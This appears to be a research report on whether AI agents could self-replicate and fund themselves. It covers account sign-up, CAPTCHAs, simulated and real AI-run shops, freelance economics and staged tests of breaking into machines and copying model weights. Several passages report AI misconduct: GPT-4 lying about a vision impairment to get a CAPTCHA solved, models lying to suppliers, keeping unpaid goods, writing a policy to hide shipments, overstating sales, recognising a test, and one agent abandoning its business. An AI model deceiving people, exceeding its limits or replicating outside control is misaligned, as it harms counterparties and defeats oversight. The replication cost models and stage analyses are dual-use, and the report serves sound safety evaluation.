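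Some hosts also ask for proof of identity, which a person provides by photographing a passport or driving licence. An agent has no such document. In *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, models that handled hosts' websites well failed the identity check completely.

A person paying by card knows roughly how much money is in the account, but an AI agent may not. In May 2025, imaginary credit cards repeatedly sidetracked the Village agents. Agents can also lose track of real income. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 won a contest to sell merchandise, but AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that it claimed twice as many sales as it had made, apparently because it misread its sales dashboard. An agent that misread its bank balance this way could order a server it couldn't afford.

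The customer now has a password and usually an access key, a string of characters that lets programs control the server. A person's browser saves the password, but an agent must store both where it can find them later and nobody else can see them. In June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally posted its password on Twitter while asking for technical help, and Twitter suspended its account. In October, agents spent the last day of a project trying to fix a two-space indentation error in a file. They knew what was wrong, but login failures and interface problems kept them from uploading the corrected file, and they missed their deadline.

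Companies have begun to limit the damage from leaked keys. *Building the agentic cloud* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, announces automatic revocation of leaked keys and narrower permissions. These measures protect customers from thieves, but an agent that exposes its own key may also lose access to its server.

When a bill comes due weeks or months later, a person gets a reminder or has already set up automatic payment, but an agent has to carry the due date through many rewritings of its own notes. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes this process in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it grows too long. This tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. A note that a payment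 problem "should be fixed, check on Friday" could become "payment problem fixed". Village goals last only a few weeks, so the project offers little direct evidence about bills that arrive once a year.

### Screen control has largely caught up

yusu, in *Computer Use*, describes screen control as a modern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. In 1956 a program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark of mathematical logic. In 2025 far more powerful programs still couldn't reliably order groceries. When the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked OpenAI's Operator, an early screen-using agent, to order 16 items, it took more than 30 minutes and he had to step in several times. He could do the job himself in less than four minutes.

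The standard test of this ability is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that involve websites, desktop programs and files. A program checks the final state of the computer, so an agent can't pass merely by reporting success. Steel.dev's guide to such tests gives the original results for people and for the best early model. The technology site Greverse lists later scores for Anthropic's Claude models, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives the official results as of August 2026.

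| Who did the tasks | Date | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the original study | – | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 14.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Best agent system | August 2026 | 90.2% |
| People, in the original study | – | 72.4% |

Agents reached the human level on OSWorld in early 2026 and had clearly passed it by August. The comparison is rough because the August scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a more standardised version of the test, while the human figure comes from the original.

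The OSWorld benchmark probably understates how well agents can fill in a sign-up form, which must be a good deal easier than the average OSWorld task. If each step of a seven-step chore such as renting a server were as hard as an average task, an agent that scores 86% and has only one try at each step would complete the chore about 35% of the time. The same calculation using people's score implies that they would manage to rent a server only about 10% of the time, which is plainly wrong.

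Newer tests are longer. One setting of OSWorld 2.0 allows agents up to 500 steps, compared with 100 in Fable 5's run on the older test. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% in that setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Yutori's figures are partial scores, which give credit for unfinished work, but an agent trying to rent a server must complete the registration to get one.

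Open-weight models are much further behind. Kimi 2.6, which Tekofsky ranks among the most capable of them, scored 14.4% on OSWorld 2.0, under a lower step limit than Fable 5.1 had. GPT-5.5, whose weights are private, scored 49.5% in the same listing. Some agents have therefore caught up with people, but not the open-weight ones, which are the most readily available for rogue replication.

The agents in the Village improved over the same period. Tekofsky reports that o3 regularly imagined resources and abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2, which joined in late 2025, had done neither. Claude Opus 4.5 worked almost twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its actions were more reliable, and it played 15 games in a chess tournament while the older model played 8. These comparisons involve only one copy of each model, and some of the differences may come from the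 memories each copy had accumulated.

In spring 2026 the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser with newer agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents built several websites and produced a promotional video but raised only $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. By then, operating a computer was no longer the agents' main difficulty. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the project. People could also no longer join the agents' chat, so they weren't there to help or donate. Kozobarich adds that the agents had rules against contacting strangers and hesitated to open social media accounts.

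### Barriers built to stop programs

In 2026 tests, the models that were best at ordinary computer work were not the best at solving CAPTCHAs, so CAPTCHAs must test more than screen control. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of purpose-built puzzle. Some tests surrounded the puzzle with distracting page content, made it harder, or checked how the model had worked as well as its answer. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of five models solved.

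| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Way of working also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

A model can match people at everyday computer work and still fail most CAPTCHAs. According to Greverse, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same on OSWorld, at 72.7% and 72.5%. On plain CAPTCHA pages, however, Opus solved 90% and Sonnet 35%.

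The kind of failure depended on how strong the model was. Weak models misread distorted text or picked the wrong category. Middling ones often found the right target but clicked or dragged imprecisely. The strongest failed mainly at puzzles where they had to act in a set order or keep track of how the pieces moved. Only some puzzle types had a harder version or a check on how the model worked, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But the drop also appears within the eight types that had this check, where Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88% of the time without it and passed only 24% of the time with it.

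It's hard to tell from these percentages how well websites are protected. If its attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 45% of the time would get through at least once in three tries about 83% of the time. A website can prevent this by counting failed attempts and blocking further ones. Song and colleagues also didn't recreate all the detection systems that commercial websites use, which would presumably make it harder for agents to get through, though newer models may do better. The level of protection also depends partly on how much inconvenience website owners will impose on human customers, since harder puzzles are harder for people too.

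Two people who ran projects with AI agents have described trouble opening accounts. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall* describes an AI-run studio that could not get into two code-hosting services because of verification puzzles. It concludes that the signup form, not the work itself, limits what such a company can do alone. In *168 Cycles Blocked*, blazov found services that let programs publish articles once they had a key, but the only way to open an account was through a web page made for people. These are anecdotes and don't show how often agents get in, but they suggest that opening an account can be harder for an agent than anything it does with the account afterwards.

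Websites can also remove an agent after it signs up. Reddit banned OpenAI's o1 during the Village's 2025 fundraiser. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 tried to post on the forums Hacker News and LessWrong and found that its writing didn't look human. An agent therefore has to avoid looking like a program for as long as it needs an account, and a single successful sign-up doesn't show that it can.

### The hired worker of 2023

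The best-known story about an agent and a CAPTCHA comes from the ARC team's tests of GPT-4, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, to have a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

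*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, points out that much of the plan GPT-4 followed when it hired and deceived a human came from people, although news reports said the AI had acted on its own initiative. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the fullest account. The researchers gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it, and told it to hire somebody. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typing, and was lenient when its commands were ambiguous.

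The worker opened an account on another website, as he had been hired to do. When the model tried to log in to the account, a CAPTCHA stopped it. The model proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, but the model came up with the lie about poor eyesight itself.

GPT-4 still failed to log in. After the worker sent his second answer, the model gave him a five-star review and a 10% tip before returning to the login page. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run.

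ARC's team at first helped GPT-4 past small obstacles to look for abilities just beyond its reach, but stopped doing so in later tests. Overall, the team found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. This finding was preliminary because the team tested early versions of the model and did not train any of them for the task.

Today's leading models can browse, type and read images without a researcher's help, and they work faster, so a puzzle is less likely to expire before they solve it. This removes most of the difficulties that GPT-4 had with using the screen, but an agent still needs an account, a card and money, all of which the researchers had supplied.

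### What a better model cannot supply

A hosting provider asks for a name and a means of payment because it wants somebody to bill and somebody to hold responsible if the server sends spam. An agent needs a person or company to accept those obligations, however capable it becomes.

Agents with a human backer can now open accounts and pay for services with little difficulty. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register web addresses and receive access keys on behalf of a user. The user logs in to Stripe, a payments company, which confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. It limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit. The user must also accept Cloudflare's terms and add a card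 if none is on file, but the agent does everything else.

This arrangement replaces the form, the confirmation codes and the typing of card details with a few commands, and it stores the key automatically. The 2025 Village agents had trouble with several of these steps, and they would have found opening an account much easier this way, even with the same models. This makes account opening a problematic measure of ability, since a sudden rise in the number of accounts agents open may be due to companies starting to accept them as customers.

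An agent outside human control gains less from the change. Somebody still has to lend it an identity, and every account it opens with that identity can be traced to the same customer. Investigators can find that customer, and Stripe can stop the payments. For an agent that starts with nothing, getting an identity was therefore about as hard in late 2026 as in 2023, although agents had become far better at using the websites.

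Many agents, however, work from a user's existing account, as BobClaw did with Alice's. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reports that xAI's Grok Bot, launched in 2026, gives each agent its own cloud computer. An agent that escaped its user's control in such a set-up would already have a machine and, for a while, the user's means of payment. It would need a new account and its own income only once the user noticed the charges or the provider shut it off.

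## Can an agent keep a business or project going for weeks?

An agent that has an account must keep paying for it. If it rents its servers and its model, it survives only as long as it earns more than it spends. Its monthly budget is

surplus = R − G − M − S − E,

where R is income from customers, G the cost of goods and sales fees, M the model company's charges, S the rent for servers, and E the money lost through mistakes such as refunds and duplicate orders. An agent with savings B can run a monthly deficit D for B/D months. To multiply, it must also put aside K, the money a new copy needs to get going, which takes K/surplus months. However easy the copying is, a self-funding population can't grow faster than its surplus allows.

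An agent that does small programming jobs online might take 500 actions a day. If the model reads 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and recent history for each action and writes 300, it reads 300 million tokens and writes 4.5 million in a 30-day month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the month would cost $2,580. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists median prices of $2 and $10 for comparable models, which would lower the cost to $645. It also lists a 98% discount for stored text that the model has already processed. We assume that this discount covers 90% of the reading, that a small server costs $20 and that the jobs bring in $1,000.

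| | Fable 5.2, no discount | Fable 5.2, with discount | Median-priced model, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Model charges | $2,580 | $463 | $645 |
| Server | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Surplus before mistakes | −$1,600 | $517 | $335 |

With $500 in savings, the first agent lasts nine days. The third can save enough in about two months to run a copy for a month, but a single $335 refund to an unhappy customer would wipe out a month's surplus. The workload and income are invented, but the first two agents use the same model, so the difference between their results shows how much depends on the harness. A replicator that runs its own copy of the weights avoids the model charges but pays a much higher server bill.

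### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by having them run businesses. Its first such test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent looked for wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and told a second agent, which stood in for a human helper, to fill the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought.

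Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. A run ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at cost.

| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
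|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500, and in its worst run it sold nothing. The person played only once, so we can't tell how much human results vary, though they thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the game.

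Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation. Sometimes they came later that day. The agent tried to restock from the storeroom, got an error because it was empty, and went looking for a cause, when waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules and treated ten days without sales as failure. It announced that the business had closed, then found that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue, though it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and wrote daily threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. It had checked for the goods only once, before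 they arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business was over. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, which it could have seen all along. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

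Limited memory doesn't seem to explain why the models stopped selling. The harness showed each model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but Backlund and Petersson found almost no relationship across nine models between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.167). On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini did worse when given a larger memory.

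These nine averages are weak evidence against the idea that agents broke down simply because the text they had to read kept growing. They don't rule out forgetting as a cause, because if an agent loses track of an old order on day 51, the harm may not appear until weeks later.

### A full year of business

Andon Labs later released a longer and harsher test, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

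Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports scores and the cost of running three of the models.

| Model | Final balance | Model charges for the year | Gain after charges and the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three would easily cover their own costs. The simulation overstates their profitability, though, because an agent in it sends only about 8 to 16 messages a day, sells from a site that already has customers, and pays nothing for the helper who stocks the machine.

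In early 2025, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days, and some stopped working altogether. On the new test, Andon Labs finds that the top performers work at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Much of the remaining difference between the top models may therefore come from commercial skill rather than from staying on task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

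A model's general ability predicts its score only loosely. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. Fable 5.2, released in November and first on Artificial Analysis' overall index, came twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real business, where mistaking a real supplier for a fictional one would be a different problem.

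Some of the money came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Real suppliers, who can check a rival's prices or stop delivering, tolerate this less than simulated ones. Astra got the highest score without ever lying.

There are now many benchmarks similar to *Vending-Bench*. *AutoVend* (2026), in which agents run vending machines at several sites, lists others from the same year that simulate a supermarket, single online shops and groups of shops that share a warehouse. It notes that it is hard to tell from a final balance alone why an agent succeeded or failed.

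### Claude runs a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had a notes tool, web search and a way to chat with customers, and was told in its instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

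Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop. The shop lost money over time, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a while, Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Andon Labs had similar results with its other real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold credit towards future purchases at its happy-hour discount, which amounted to borrowing from customers on terms very bad for the business.

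The shop did much better in its second phase, after three things had changed at once (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, December 2025). It expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop with better tools. The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Claudius could also set reminders, check prices on suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. The staff made it follow a procedure for each new request, which included looking up prices and delivery times before promising anything. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes.

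The third change, a supervising agent, did little good. Anthropic added a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, so its review added little. A separate agent that designed and ordered clothing worked better, perhaps because it had its own job and let Claudius concentrate on snacks.

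Nobody ran the new models with the old tools, or the old model with the new ones, so Project Vend doesn't show how much each change contributed. The customers also behaved differently, since many employees had tired of pressing for discounts. *Vending-Bench 2* isolates the effect of the model better because it gives every model the same rules and tools. On that test, Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. A better model can evidently transform the result on its own, though Project Vend suggests that adopting a good procedure is easier than waiting for a better model.

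Claudius still relied on people to deliver goods, fill shelves, approve every purchase and rescue it from bad decisions. It nearly signed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. It tried to hire an employee as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that sells to strangers should expect some of them to try this. The budget counts the resulting losses in E, and a few successful attempts could cost more than the model does.

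### Agents with their own budgets in 2026

Andon Labs then gave agents larger sums. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got $100,000, a company card and a shop on a three-year lease. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. By August the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit. The news site SFGATE visited and found it without customers and losing money fast, as Slashdot relayed in September.

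In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened a café in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 in the first weeks, against more than $16,000 spent. The café had therefore spent at least $10,000 more than it had taken in. Some of the money went on one-off opening costs, and some went on 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

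Seven months after opening, the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the charges for using the AI model match or exceed the café's takings, even before counting coffee, wages and rent.

The true result is worse once human help is counted. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and formally employs the staff, and people at both businesses serve the customers. Even unpaid help should count as a cost if we want to know whether an agent could manage alone. One hour of help a day at $20 an hour adds $600 a month, nearly as much as the median-priced model costs in the earlier example.

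These losses are weak evidence about a replicator that works online, because it would need no premises or baristas and because shops run by people often lose money too. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. If so, profit may not be its owners' main aim. But the shop lost money despite press attention, which is free advertising that few new shops get.

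The AI Village's charity fundraisers, where the agents sold nothing and needed no premises, raised less in 2026 than in 2025. Across all these cases, agents were far better at setting up a venture than at attracting people to it. Finding customers doesn't fit well among either the prestigious or the mundane skills, but a self-funding replicator needs customers.

### Freelance work

Selling digital work is a more likely business for a replicator, since customers already post jobs and pay online. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do such work to a client's standard. The test, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects from freelance markets, in fields such as design, video and architecture. People compare the agent's work with what a paid freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept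 the agent's version. In October 2025, the best agent's work met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

That result predates every model in the September 2026 table above, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. It does help to show what success rate a freelance agent needs. If a job pays V, an attempt costs c and the client accepts the work with probability q, the agent makes money on average only if

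qV > c.

Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its own test suite at $26.54 with Fable 5.2 on its highest setting. If attempting a $200 job cost the same, the agent would break even at an acceptance rate of 13%. At an acceptance rate of 2.5%, it would lose about $21.50 per attempt.

In practice it would need far more than 13%. Clients leave reviews, and a freelancer who disappoints six out of seven clients will soon have none. The formula also counts a rejected job only as unpaid, but a client who paid in advance will want a refund. An unreliable agent therefore loses income both from the jobs it fails and from the jobs nobody offers it. It can avoid some of these losses by declining work it can't do, if it can tell which jobs those are.

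### Notes, summaries and checklists

A business that runs for months produces more text than a model can read at once. Fable 5.2's limit, called its context window, is a million tokens. The freelance agent in the budget example writes 150,000 tokens a day, so its output would fill that window within a week. Using the whole window is also expensive. At full price, reading a million tokens costs $8 per action, or $4,000 a day for 500 actions. Even with the 98% discount, it would cost $80 a day, far more than the agent earns. An agent on a budget therefore has to work from a short extract of its history.

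Harnesses usually keep the latest messages and let the model write notes or summaries of the rest. For a note to help months later, the agent must write it correctly, keep it, find it at the right moment and act on it. Agents have failed at each of these steps in documented cases.

Mona ordered supplies again because its earlier orders had left the context window and it had no reminder of them. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never reread them, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason.

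Luna wrote an attendance policy for its shop and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It gave warnings and arranged training but took no further action for months. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. A larger memory wouldn't have helped, because the policy was in storage the whole time and Luna had no reason to look for it.

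Other notes do harm because the agent follows them. In the September tests, Grok 4.7 turned a single bad decision into a habit by writing in its notes, as a standing policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Agents also trust their memory too much. Andon Labs finds that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true price in view or made the number up on purpose.

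The fixes that worked in Project Vend removed the need for the agent to remember things. The stock list showed Claudius what an item had cost whenever it set a price, and the procedure for new requests made it check the facts before it could make a promise. A harness can similarly show a replicator its bills on their due dates, so forgetting them is unlikely to hold agents back for long.

Checklists help less when the agent has misunderstood its situation. A rule to check the storeroom before complaining would have saved most of the failed vending businesses, but someone could write that rule only after seeing the failures. An agent on its own has to discover its bad rules, often with no clearer sign than a falling bank balance. A replicator that passes its notes to each new copy also passes on its mistaken policies, so the copies may all fail in the same way. A large population would then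 offer less protection against failure than you would expect from its size.

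## At which stage do attempts at self-replication fail?

An agent that earns enough to pay its bills still has to produce copies that work. To copy a whole model, it needs a machine, control of that machine, the model file, and software that runs the model there. The copy must then be able to copy itself the same way. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence since 2023. In every test, they completed some stages for the agent or made them easy, which partly determines where the runs fail.

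Simply counting lost runs can mislead. Suppose 100 runs face two stages, each of which stops half the runs that reach it. The first stage loses 50 runs and the second only 25, though they are equally hard. It is better to compare pass rates among the runs that reached each stage. For an agent that breaks into a machine and then copies a model there,

P(working copy) = P(control) × P(copy, given control).

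If the agent gains control 90% of the time and then finishes the copy 20% of the time, it succeeds in 18% of runs. Always gaining control would raise that to 20%, while always finishing the copy would raise it to 90%.

### Early tests

The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 failed too many tasks to show which stage was weakest, even though the researchers gave them accounts.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on what they call self-proliferation and split the tasks into milestones. To learn more from agents that got stuck, they measured how much expert help an agent needed to reach each milestone it couldn't reach alone. They found no strong dangerous abilities in these models.

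By the end of 2024, some open-weight models could complete the copying stage in isolation. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The models already had access to the place where the copy would run. Copying took roughly 30 steps, mostly writing short programs and typing commands, which language models do well. By the compounding formula, Qwen's 90% success rate over 30 steps means about one unrepaired error in every 285 steps. At that rate, Qwen would finish a 500-step job only about 17% of the time.

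In 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. The smallest of those 11 had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The other 21 never managed to copy themselves, although they didn't have to break into anything, earn money or hide.

### RepliBench and the gap between parts and whole

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which covers much more of the route. It has 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains: obtaining money and machines, getting a copy of the weights out of the developer's systems, setting the model up on new machines, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families.

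According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, except when they had to pass identity checks. They were weak at setting up copies on the machines and keeping access to those machines. Recursive Replication, a family of tasks in these weak areas, comes closest to real self-replication, because the agent has to deploy copies across a network and the copies then have to do the same.

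AISI scores the families separately and doesn't claim that an agent that passed them all could replicate from start to finish. The chance of completing every stage can be far lower than the separate scores. If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% requires only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt. An agent with that chance at each of four stages would complete all four in a row about once in 50,000 tries. If it could attempt each stage up to ten times without starting over, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. An agent's chance of replicating therefore depends heavily on whether a failure at one stage destroys its earlier work.

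Models' scores on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to December 2025 figures from AISI that the research group Palisade cites in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its tests.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade's experiments, published in May 2026, combined two stages that earlier researchers had tested separately. The agent had to break into a web application on another machine, take full control of that machine, find the model files on its own machine, transfer them to the other machine and start the model there. The largest model's files totalled about 119 gigabytes. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

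The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results therefore measure how well they can install a model, not whether they replicated themselves, which none of them did.

The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage. It leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

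| Model | Runs | Took control | Found the files | Moved them | Started the model | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 97% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 92% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
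| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 26% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 23% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

(GPT-5.1 found the files slightly more often than it took control because an agent could look for them before breaking in.)

Of the 228 failed runs by Claude and GPT models, 215 failed after the agent had taken control of the target. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 gained control in a combined 122 runs but never produced a working copy.

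As models improved, they also began to fail at later stages. In mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 failed most of its runs while moving the files. By the end of the year, Opus 4.5 usually moved them, but 20 of the 26 models it started never answered a request. Opus 4.6 failed at that last step in only five runs. The GPT models improved in the same order. GPT-5 failed about half its runs while moving the files and the rest before the model started, whereas GPT-5.4 usually moved the files but then failed to start the model.

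Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. With 36 runs per model, the true rate behind the 81% could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. Casanova-Mazet, an outside commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this speed of improvement the new part of the result. The routine stage did come last for the Claude models in this test, which fits the last-arrival claim, but they caught up on it less than a year after break-ins had become near-certain.

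### The open-weight models failed at both stages

The Qwen models' failures divide almost evenly, with 59 runs lost before the agent had control and 63 afterwards. Two of the four models lost more runs at the break-in than after it. The pass rates point more clearly to copying:

| Model | P(control) | P(copy, given control) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 16% |
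| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 57% |

Three of the models were clearly more likely to fail at copying than at the other stage. The fourth, Qwen3.6-27B, was about equally likely to fail at either.

Some attempts failed at a step that sounds trivial, starting a second agent. Palisade split the job between two agents to save room in the model's context window. The first broke into the target and then had to start the second, which did the copying. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.6-35B took control of the target in 55 runs between them but started the second agent in only 25, even though the instructions explicitly required it. Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller than either, missed this step only once in 28 runs, so model size doesn't explain the difference. The Claude and GPT models did the whole job as single agents, so comparisons between them and the Qwen models are less exact.

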